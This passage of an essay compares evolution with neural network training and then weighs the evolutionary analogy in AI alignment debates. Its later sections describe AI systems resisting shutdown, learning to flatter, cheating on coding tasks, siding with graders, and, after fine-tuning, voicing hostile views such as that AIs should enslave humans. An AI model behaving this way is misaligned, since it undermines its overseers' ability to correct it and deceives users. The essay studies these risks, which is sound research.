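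If the rewards differ, a head start may have only a temporary effect. Geodesic supposes that honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks while cheating always earns the reward. If cheating is rare enough at first, the AI learns to work honestly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. In the average dynamics of Geodesic's mathematical model, history permanently affects only choices between equally rewarded actions.

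The choice between two motives can be of this kind. Geodesic also simulated an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thought that produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two were indistinguishable during training but behaved differently in new situations. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that found similar effects in language models fine-tuned to start with a mixture of behaviours. Those models were artificial, and Geodesic does not present its toy model as proof that ordinary language models behave this way. The toy model has only one task, and its exact behaviour depends on how scores determine probabilities.

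### Which properties depend on history?

These experiments suggest a partial answer to Losos's question. Properties tend to repeat across runs if training strongly favours one version of them, and to depend on history if several versions do equally well. Average accuracy and the order of learning are mostly repeatable, apart from occasional failed runs. Answers to individual questions vary more, and the rule a model applies to unfamiliar inputs can differ completely. Similarly, all 12 populations of bacteria became fitter, but through different mutations. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports the same result for viruses.

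Citrate use is an exception to this rule, because it brought a large advantage but still depended on history. Selection can act only on variants that appear. Similarly, RL can act only on strategies the model tries, so whether the model learns even a highly rewarded strategy may depend on what it could already do when RL began.

A model's goals are likely to depend on its training history when several goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. Developers could test for this by repeating the later stages of training with different seeds and comparing the models in situations unlike those they trained on. If the models behaved differently, that would show that the training had not determined which goals they learned. Similar behaviour would be weaker evidence that it had, because runs that start from the same pretrained model might all inherit the same fault.

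## Controlled experiments: networks evolved and networks trained by gradient descent

Changing the random seed shows how much of a network is due to chance. Researchers can also keep the task the same and change the method, evolving one network and training another by gradient descent. If the two processes are alike in the ways that matter, they should find similar solutions.

### Two ways to evolve a network

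A genetic algorithm can evolve both cellular automata and neural networks. In each generation it keeps the best few percent and replaces the rest with copies of those survivors, whose parameters have small random changes. Some versions also recombine two parents, on the theory that good "building blocks" will accumulate. The population meets Lewontin's three conditions, although an engineer decides what counts as fitness.

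An evolution strategy, in the form that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2017, has only one parent at a time:

1. Make N copies of the parent and add different random numbers to the parameters of each.
2. Measure the reward of each copy.
3. Average the random changes, weighting each by its copy's reward.
4. Move the parent a little way along this average and discard the copies.

The average gives an estimate of the gradient:

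g = (1/(Nσ²)) Σ v_i r_i

Here v_i is the random change to copy i, r_i is its reward, and σ is the typical size of the changes. Take the loss (θ − 3)² again, with θ = 0 and the reward equal to minus the loss. Suppose σ is 0.1 and two copies have changes of 0.1 and −0.1. Their rewards are −8.41 and −9.61, so g is 0.12/0.02 = 6. This is exactly the downhill slope of the loss at θ = 0, and the algorithm found it without calculating a derivative.

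An evolution strategy blends all the copies into the next parent, so no copy has descendants of its own. This makes it further from natural selection than a genetic algorithm is.

### How closely evolution strategies follow the gradient

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that as the number of copies grows, the estimate approaches the result of nudging the parameters and measuring the effect. With a realistic number of copies, the match is much worse. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Zhang, Clune and Stanley evolved a network with about 3.3 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 10,000 copies per step. The correlation between the estimate and the true gradient, which they computed at each step by backpropagation, averaged only 3.9%. By comparison, gradients from two different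 samples of 50 images had a correlation of 39%.

Yet the evolved network reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for SGD. As in Whitelam's algorithm, the random errors partly cancel over many steps while the movement along the gradient adds up.

To check whether the extra noise was the only difference, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to SGD until its updates had the same low correlation with the true gradient as the evolution strategy's. The two methods then had almost identical learning curves, and even their brief rises and dips coincided when they received the same images in the same order. The researchers estimated from experiments with noisy SGD that an evolution strategy would need a correlation of about 20% to match ordinary SGD, which would take about 274,000 copies per step.

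This is strong evidence that an evolution strategy with small mutations is a noisy form of gradient descent, at least on an easy task. Zhang and colleagues kept the mutation size, σ, at 0.002 throughout, and the two methods start to differ when σ is larger.

### When a solution has to survive mutation

Gradient descent improves the performance of one network, while an evolution strategy improves the average performance of mutated copies of a parent network. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrated the difference with two-parameter fitness landscapes. One was a hill with a crater of zero fitness at the top. With large mutations, the evolution strategy placed the parent in the middle of the crater, because most of its copies landed on the high ground around the crater. With very small mutations, the parent stopped at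 the crater's edge, as gradient descent did. On another landscape, a path narrowed as it rose. Gradient descent followed it to the end, but an evolution strategy with large mutations stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides.

The researchers then compared three methods of teaching a simulated humanoid robot to walk: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They took ten networks from each method, all of which walked about equally well, and applied 1,000 random changes to each network. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. Those from the genetic algorithm were the least robust, even when the changes were no larger than the mutations they had evolved with.

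The genetic algorithm's solutions were no more robust than TRPO's, even though TRPO never encounters random changes to the parameters. This suggests that natural selection doesn't favour robust solutions in general. The genetic algorithm may not have favoured them because it kept only the best 5% of each generation, so a parent could succeed with a few excellent offspring even if most of the others failed. Its mutations were also nine times smaller than those in the evolution strategy, because larger ones prevented it from learning. The result fits the experiments on survival of the flattest, in which robust organisms won only at high mutation rates. Robustness seems to depend on the size of the mutations and the rule for choosing parents, so knowing that a network evolved isn't enough to predict whether it is robust.

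### Evolving large language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters, although engineers had long assumed that such methods could not handle models with billions of parameters. The strategy used only 30 copies of the model per step. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

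Later comparisons found a much smaller difference or none. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by a few points. The results vary a lot with the set-up. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 37% with the evolution strategy and 15% with GRPO in Qiu's experiments, but 53% and 56% in Abdi's. The evolution strategy's original advantage may therefore reflect a weak GRPO baseline.

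To compare behaviour, Qiu and colleagues also rewarded models for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, whether or not they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even without this penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that tricks that exploit the reward rarely work after random changes to the parameters, so a method that rewards many randomly changed copies of a model will tend to avoid them. Lehman's results make this plausible, but the evidence comes from one task with four runs per setting, and the researchers did not test whether such changes stopped the tricks from working.

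The evolution strategy had a different side effect. Abdi and colleagues found that after the model stopped improving at Countdown, its score on an older test of common sense kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO the score stayed stable. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) suggest a possible cause of this forgetting in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

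Most of that movement was a random walk. In directions that do not affect the reward, an average of N random changes is still not exactly zero, and the small errors accumulate. Hoy and colleagues derive the expected distance from the starting point:

distance² = α²Td/N

Here α is the learning rate (0.00075), T the number of steps (100), d the number of parameters (4 billion) and N the number of copies (30). With these values the formula gives a distance of 87, and after 400 steps it gives 173. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

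This structurally parallels genetic drift. In a population of N individuals, the average of a trait that does not affect fitness changes by chance each generation, and the variance of that change is the trait's heritable variance divided by N. If the heritable variance stays constant, the expected squared change over T generations is T times as large. Replacing the heritable variance with α² gives the formula for one parameter. Gradient descent produces no such change, because the gradient is zero in any direction that does not affect the reward. The parallel therefore applies to evolved networks but not to trained ones, which supports the earlier distinction between drift and the noise in SGD.

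Drift can be harmful, because directions that do not matter for the new task may matter for older abilities. Two models can therefore have the same score on the task they were trained for but differ on others. In Hoy's experiment, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model improved by 2.2 points, but the GRPO model got slightly worse.

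### One picture, two networks

The sharpest reported contrast between evolved and trained networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated and recombined offspring. A small neural network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. An algorithm called NEAT changed the networks' weights and occasionally added units and connections, so the initially small networks grew over the generations.

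In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that drew a skull and converted it into a layered network that computed the same function. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

The network's input is a position, so researchers can also draw each unit's output as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted. Different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and the two sides did not match until the final layer.

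Next, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make one eye wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because one part of the network handles both sides of the face and separate features have separate controls. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, including a butterfly that *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also discusses. Rotating the units' outputs mathematically did not reveal a hidden order in the trained network.

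The experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internal organisation, but not that evolution produces the tidier kind. Picbreeder's users kept whatever looked interesting and were not selecting for a skull, so an image that resembled an egg could become the ancestor of a teapot. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later changes built on the symmetry. SGD had a fixed target from the start, and nothing in its training favoured finding symmetry first. Natural selection has no distant target either, but it also lacks a person who likes symmetrical pictures and can see which ones have potential.

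Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT without human users and made the Picbreeder images its explicit targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests a disorder similar to that of networks trained by gradient descent. If so, the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Gradient descent without a fixed target is still missing from the comparison, and Kumar and colleagues write that no established method for it exists.

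The two skull networks also differed in their starting points. Converting the evolved network into layers required giving a weight of zero to every connection it lacked. SGD started with random weights on all of these connections, and nothing in the training favored removing them. In addition, the skull is one of the site's best-known images, chosen from thousands, and famous discoveries may have unusually orderly networks.

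Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such examples cannot establish whether a model is fractured, because the trained network in their own experiment drew a perfect skull despite its internal disorder. Researchers would have to look inside the language models to find out.

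### What makes a network modular?

A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Many biological networks are modular, but networks that evolve in a computer to do a fixed task usually are not. In two well-known experiments, researchers found ways to evolve modular ones.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks that looked at a small grid of pixels and had to recognise objects on its left and right sides. With a fixed goal, the networks did not evolve separate modules for the two sides. The researchers then switched the goal every few generations between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side". Both goals require recognising a left object and a right object, and they differ only in how the two answers are combined. If a network has a separate module for each side, a few mutations can adapt it to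 the new goal, so its descendants adapt faster after each change. Under the switching goals, the networks evolved to be modular and adapted quickly to each change.

In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found a simpler way to evolve modular networks. They kept the goal fixed but selected for fewer or shorter connections as well as good performance, since real nerve fibres use energy and material. The resulting networks were more modular than those selected for performance alone, and they adapted to new tasks more quickly.

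An engineer can easily add a penalty on connections to gradient descent by including it in the loss. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave every unit a position in space and penalised connections according to their length. They also let units swap places during training, because gradient descent alone could leave a unit stuck far from the units it connected to. A network that had to compute two unrelated formulas separated into two parts. Gradient descent can therefore produce modules under much the same pressure that produced them in evolution.

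In another test with the Picbreeder networks, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only when the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range. This supports the suspicion that the extra connections contributed to the disorder in the network Kumar trained to draw the skull.

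Changing goals may be less effective at producing modularity under gradient descent than under evolution. In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, modularity helped because useful combinations of many mutations are rare. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at each step, so a non-modular network is at less of a disadvantage when the goal changes. Researchers could test this by training networks with SGD on the same pair of alternating goals and comparing them with networks trained on alternating goals that share no subproblems.

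### Selection and learning together

Evolution and learning both shape animals. An animal that learns well may leave more offspring, so selection can favour genes that make learning easier, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It corresponds to mapping (b), which has an outer and an inner loop.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated both evolution and learning. They trained each network in a population briefly by gradient descent, then scored it. The highest-scoring networks became parents, but they passed on the weights they had before training, with random changes.

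One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training than the first generation had been. But they learned it in 148 passes through the data, while networks with ordinary random weights needed about 1,600. They also learned to separate all levels of category at once, whereas ordinary networks separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks failed as quickly as untrained ones, though their movements had something in common with those of successful networks.

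The work appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the journal eLife published it with reviews in August 2026. Its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had already simulated selection on the starting point for learning in 1987, and that the study's method was nearly the same as one from 2020. The reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on how much the networks were trained in each generation. The other reviewer wanted networks evolved on a range of tasks, because Midler and Vazquez had evolved and tested theirs on the same one, so the faster learning might not extend to other tasks.

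That reviewer also asked how much selection contributed, and proposed a comparison in which a network repeatedly trains a little and receives random changes, without selection. But that network would carry what it learned from one round to the next, and Midler and Vazquez's method prevents learning from being inherited. A closer control would keep their method but choose the parents at random.

The control matters because mutation alone could explain much of the result. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without any selection, 4,000 generations of mutation would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.6, roughly ten times the original spread. Larger starting weights can shorten the early plateau in training and make a network learn its features together. Both effects resemble what Midler and Vazquez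 found, so the networks may have learned faster because of drift.

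## One historical case: what human evolution says about the goals of trained AI

In Midler and Vazquez's simulation, selection shaped the networks' starting weights and learning then adjusted them. Evolution and learning also shaped human minds, and some AI safety researchers think this history shows what to expect from trained AI. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people care much about how many copies of their genes exist. By the same reasoning, an AI that developers train for one goal may end up with another. This argument rests on a single case, because nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether the result would be the same.

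### From fitness to condoms

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both by having offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used it to illustrate a general problem. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

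An optimiser can produce another optimiser. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the first a base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). Evolution was a base optimiser, and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Gradient descent is also a base optimiser, and a network that learned to search through plans would be a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective need not match the base optimiser's. For example, people who decide not to have children may be doing well by their own standards but very badly by the standard of fitness.

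Hubinger and colleagues also give an example from AI. Suppose an AI earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either goal. If the AI later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to either. The inner alignment problem is making a system's own objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what the developers intended. They offer human evolution only as an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

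Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), stresses that humans did not adopt fitness as their goal when they became able to understand it. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Humans could in principle do both in order to spread their genes, but they invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the argument for a general audience. Its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains why selection produces such minds. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could have understood winter, and an instinct to hide nuts was much easier to evolve than the ability to plan. It was also easier to link pleasure to the taste of sugar than to the concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good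 proxy for nutrition until people learned to make sweets.

Gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time. In the supplement's example, a chatbot can acquire something like an urge to flatter, because its training data may not distinguish between helping users and getting them to say that the AI helped.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an AI's objective might differ from the one it was trained on. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

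### The sharp left turn

Soares also predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI at some point generalises so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour fails to generalise with it. His precedent is again humans, who reached the moon although natural selection never favoured good rocket engineers. Their machines now fly higher and carry more than any animal can.

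Soares expects AIs to become more capable without coming to share their developers' goals. He argues that many different tasks require the same ways of thinking accurately, so training on almost any wide range of tasks should lead to similar skills, but nothing comparable pushes an AI's goals towards those of its developers. For example, an AI trained to let people switch it off could, as it becomes more capable, work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it has. It would then have a reason to resist, despite its training. The AI would not need to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their brains.

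These arguments can succeed or fail separately. An AI could acquire the wrong goals but improve only gradually, or its abilities could improve suddenly while it kept the goals its developers wanted.

### Pope's arithmetic

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human capabilities to overcoming a bottleneck that AI development does not have. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account what they learn is lost when they die, so only genes carry information to the next generation. Culture let humans also pass on what they had learned.

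To estimate how much faster the second route is, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only 1 in 10,000 of the brain's updates, about 120,000 survive. On these assumptions, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, but the conclusion barely depends on it. Culture would still be 120 times as fast as genes if it preserved 1 update in 10 million, and would slow to their speed only at about 1 in a billion. The choice of units is a bigger weakness, because Pope counts one generation of selection as a single step, although it can change the frequencies of thousands of genes at once, and because much of what one person learns is the same as what everyone else learns. The number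 itself therefore means little, though the calculation makes it plausible that culture made a large amount of untapped learning available.

AI developers have no comparable reserve, according to Pope. They put most of their computing power into a single large run, rather than running billions of training steps, throwing the result away and then making one small change to the code. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. Pope also cites a method with an inner and an outer loop that used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computing.

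The argument depends on mapping (b), in which a training run corresponds to a lifetime. It doesn't rule out rapid progress by other means, such as AIs speeding up AI research or collecting their own training data. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and points out that researchers can already experiment with both.

### Do we know why humans jumped ahead?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Pope sets too strict a standard. People often predict a new case from a reference class, a group of past cases that seem similar. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) objects that we would have almost no reference classes left if we had to discard every case whose mechanism we understood and did not find in AI. He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people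 consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely be less worried about AI. The actual history must therefore be evidence for worrying more.

Pope answered in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that this depends on how likely the human jump would have been without a general tendency for minds to leap ahead. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that such a tendency exists, and that it would have made the human jump certain. If the jump otherwise had only a 1% chance, learning that it happened should raise your estimate to 92%. But if culture alone gave it a 90% chance, your estimate should rise only to 11%. Pope thinks culture made the jump nearly inevitable, so the jump provides almost no evidence about AI.

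Mowshowitz also argues that the routes to rapid AI progress that Pope describes closely resemble human culture. Humans improved by working out how to teach other humans and by creating better teaching material, and AIs that do AI research or improve their training data would be doing the same. Pope replied that a sharp left turn requires both fast progress and a breakdown of existing alignment.

Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes a different step. Pope's argument begins "if we understand the mechanism", and Kulveit thinks we don't. Many animals pass on what they have learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some regions of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks useful for imitation. If animals already had ways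 around the genetic bottleneck, it is surprising that such a large advantage remained for humans to find.

Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new kind of evolution, in which ideas compete and spread between brains. This process could then produce discoveries, such as fire and trade, that no individual made alone. Alternatively, our ancestors may have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge but lacked one crucial idea. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit spell that gives anyone who can repeat it a 50% fitness advantage. Progress would then depend on finding the right string by chance, and would be more likely to come in jumps.

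The timing of farming is also puzzling. A commenter on Kulveit's post noted that *Homo sapiens* arose about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and then did so independently in six places. Because of this delay, a sudden improvement in the brain is unlikely to have caused the shift to farming. But a greater capacity for culture doesn't explain the delay either, if humans had that capacity from the start.

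Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's argument but doesn't support Soares's. If we don't know what caused the human jump, we can't conclude that the same cause is present in AI. Kulveit is generally sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps.

AI may also have a bottleneck. Kulveit points out that if you explain something new to GPT-4, what it learned doesn't carry over to a new chat. Under mapping (a), where in-context learning corresponds to a lifetime, closing the chat has the same effect as an animal's death. If models could keep and share everything they learned in use, they might improve quickly, but Pope's numbers are for brains and can't be used to estimate how quickly.

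*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AIs will be and how closely people will supervise them.

### One system or two training runs?

Pope's other argument, about goals, is that ancient and modern humans come from different training runs, because each brain learns afresh from rewards and errors in its own surroundings. A difference in their behaviour therefore does not show what one trained system does when its surroundings change, though people often talk as if evolution trained the human mind in the ancestral environment and then deployed it in the modern one. A better counterpart for a deployed AI would be an adult hunter-gatherer who suddenly arrived in a supermarket.

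Mowshowitz finds this no more reassuring. He argues that if goals depend so heavily on the details of each training run, developers could keep getting different goals as they train more capable systems on new data with new methods. Pope was baffled by this reply because, in his view, an AI's goals have to come from its training, which developers control.

We think Pope's distinction is correct for some human wants but not others. People learn to like ice cream by eating it, but newborns already prefer sweet tastes. The circuits that make sugar rewarding evolved in one environment and now operate in another. However, under mapping (b), those circuits correspond to a reward function that engineers write. The brain learns to want what its reward system rewards, and the reward system no longer tracks fitness. Junk food is then an example of an outer alignment problem, though people usually cite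 it as an inner one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that natural selection has much less control over a brain than gradient descent has over a network. Selection can change only the genome, which doesn't contain anything an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They think a person's upbringing is a better comparison to training. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

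That example supports their view, because some children follow the rules only while someone is watching. But unlike parents, who cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, developers can choose what to reward in a model.

### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala disputes the assumption, made by the argument from fitness, that evolution selected for one thing. Bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote can do well among rivals that the toxin kills. If the rivals are resistant, producing the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't produce it. Selection can therefore favour opposite traits at different times, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours each one. AI developers can keep their criterion constant, for example by always rewarding an AI for classifying pictures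 correctly. Sotala therefore expects AIs to be much more likely than humans to do what they were selected for.

One critic answered that selection consistently favours reproduction, even when the traits it favours change. It favours dark moths when they survive and reproduce better, and light moths when light ones do. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself faces changing demands, because a tactic stops earning rewards once the copies learn to counter it, but we still say that the program is trained to win. Sotala replied that training shapes such a program directly towards winning positions, whereas evolution gave people many motives, including some that have little to do with having children, such as the urge to make art.

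*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes a similar point with cows. If evolution selected humans only for fitness, then farmers also breed cows only for fitness, not for milk. If we say that farmers breed cows for milk, we should also say that nature selected humans for mating, gathering food, making allies and avoiding disease. People want most of those things, so on this description the mismatch is much smaller.

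Many people also want children, but what parents value only overlaps with fitness. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that parents would still love their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. Parents' values and fitness will probably diverge further as people gain more options. An AI that cared about something close to human values might similarly diverge from them once it could pursue its goals without limits.

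Humans have also been very successful by evolution's standard, at least so far. In the comments on Kulveit's post, one reader compared the 8 billion people alive with the 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Others replied that selection acts on genes, not species, and that birth rates in industrial countries have fallen below replacement. Either way, we can't infer what people want from how many of them there are. An AI could also score well on its training objective for a long time while having a different goal.

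Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, which is that an AI that pursues a goal in one context may not pursue it in a very different one. The strong version is that we should expect the AI's behaviour to depart from the goal beyond recognition. Sotala rejects this version because people still do most of what their ancestors did.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better analogy, because breeders choose what to select for, as AI developers do. Christiano thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, those humans would probably be that way across the whole range of ordinary human behaviour. With careful breeders, the process might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

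Dogs, for example, have become much tamer than wolves over more than ten thousand years, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should shape behaviour even more easily than a dog breeder can, since it does not need to wait for a useful mutation. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also argues that natural selection gives very little information about which traits are good, whereas a developer can specify the correct output for billions of inputs, and so can train a language model to speak English better than any dog could be bred to.

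The pessimist in the dialogue replies that breeding sometimes goes wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist answers that such results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about what they reward. The hens did what the breeders selected for, which was to lay more eggs than others in the same coop.

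A trait can also change because selection doesn't act on it. Tigers are bright orange, and this does them little harm because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Similarly, an AI could develop traits that its developers' tests don't detect. Breeders also start with an animal whose character they know well, and have never had to test an animal more intelligent than they are. Developers may not be able to create a convincing test of what an AI would do if it could escape their control.

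Language models can also understand the goal they are trained towards, unlike dogs and squirrels, and this affects the explanation for proxies. Squirrels evolved an instinct because they could not understand winter. Even humans lacked the concept of inclusive fitness until the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined it in 1964, two or three generations ago, so selection has had almost no time to favour people who understand fitness and want to maximise it. A language model learns what people mean by "helpful" during pretraining, before reinforcement learning rewards it for being helpful, and developers can keep training it long after it understands the goal.

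A mind can understand a goal without having it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that one can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and imitate friendly people without being friendly. This shows only that a model could understand helpfulness without having the goal of helping. We cannot learn from the human case how often training would produce such a model, because evolution has barely begun to select minds that understand its criterion.

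### Can the claim be tested?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems that already exist. The main chapter on goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings cookies to work might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

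Soares anticipated part of this criticism in 2022. He wrote that a model's ability to answer moral questions would be little evidence either way, and admitted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He named some things that could change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he didn't specify those thresholds in advance, so this is a weak test.

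The book's online material cites blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery by real models as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the evidence fits human drives better. This is a good reply to the claim that the drives are alien, but it doesn't answer the argument from fitness, because a drive can be human and still not be one that the developers wanted.

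A narrow version of the argument from fitness does predict that when two goals earn the same reward in training, a model may pursue the unintended one in situations where the goals require different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this much less often when they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels.

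The experiment confirms that, in small networks, skills can generalise when a goal does not. It also shows that this failure can be easy to prevent if developers know which two goals to separate. The ambiguity in the training levels is enough to explain the result without an analogy with evolution.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

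This supports the general warning that training can instil more than developers intend, but the human case gave no reason to expect this result. Evolution gave people narrow proxies, such as a taste for sugar, whereas here a narrow lesson changed the model's behaviour almost everywhere. The control experiment suggests that the model responded to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. That explanation relies on what the model had learned from human text, which has no counterpart in the story of the squirrel.

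The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues (2026) bears more directly on whether models adopt their training objective. If human evolution were a good guide, more training should have left the model pursuing proxies for the reward and not the reward itself. Instead, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. The model's goals moved closer to what its training rewarded, as a person's would if they came to care about fitness itself.

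This shouldn't reassure developers, because what the grader rewards may not be what they want. It does suggest that outer misalignment may be the greater danger with some models. But the result comes from one run without safety training, and vigji did not find the same effect in Olmo 3. Siding with the grader could also be a habit limited to situations that look like training, or a means to some other end.

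### A possibility or a probability?

Human evolution shows that a process which selects for an objective need not produce minds that want it. One case is enough to show this, even if it doesn't closely resemble AI training. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this, and the video game experiment has since shown something similar in neural networks.

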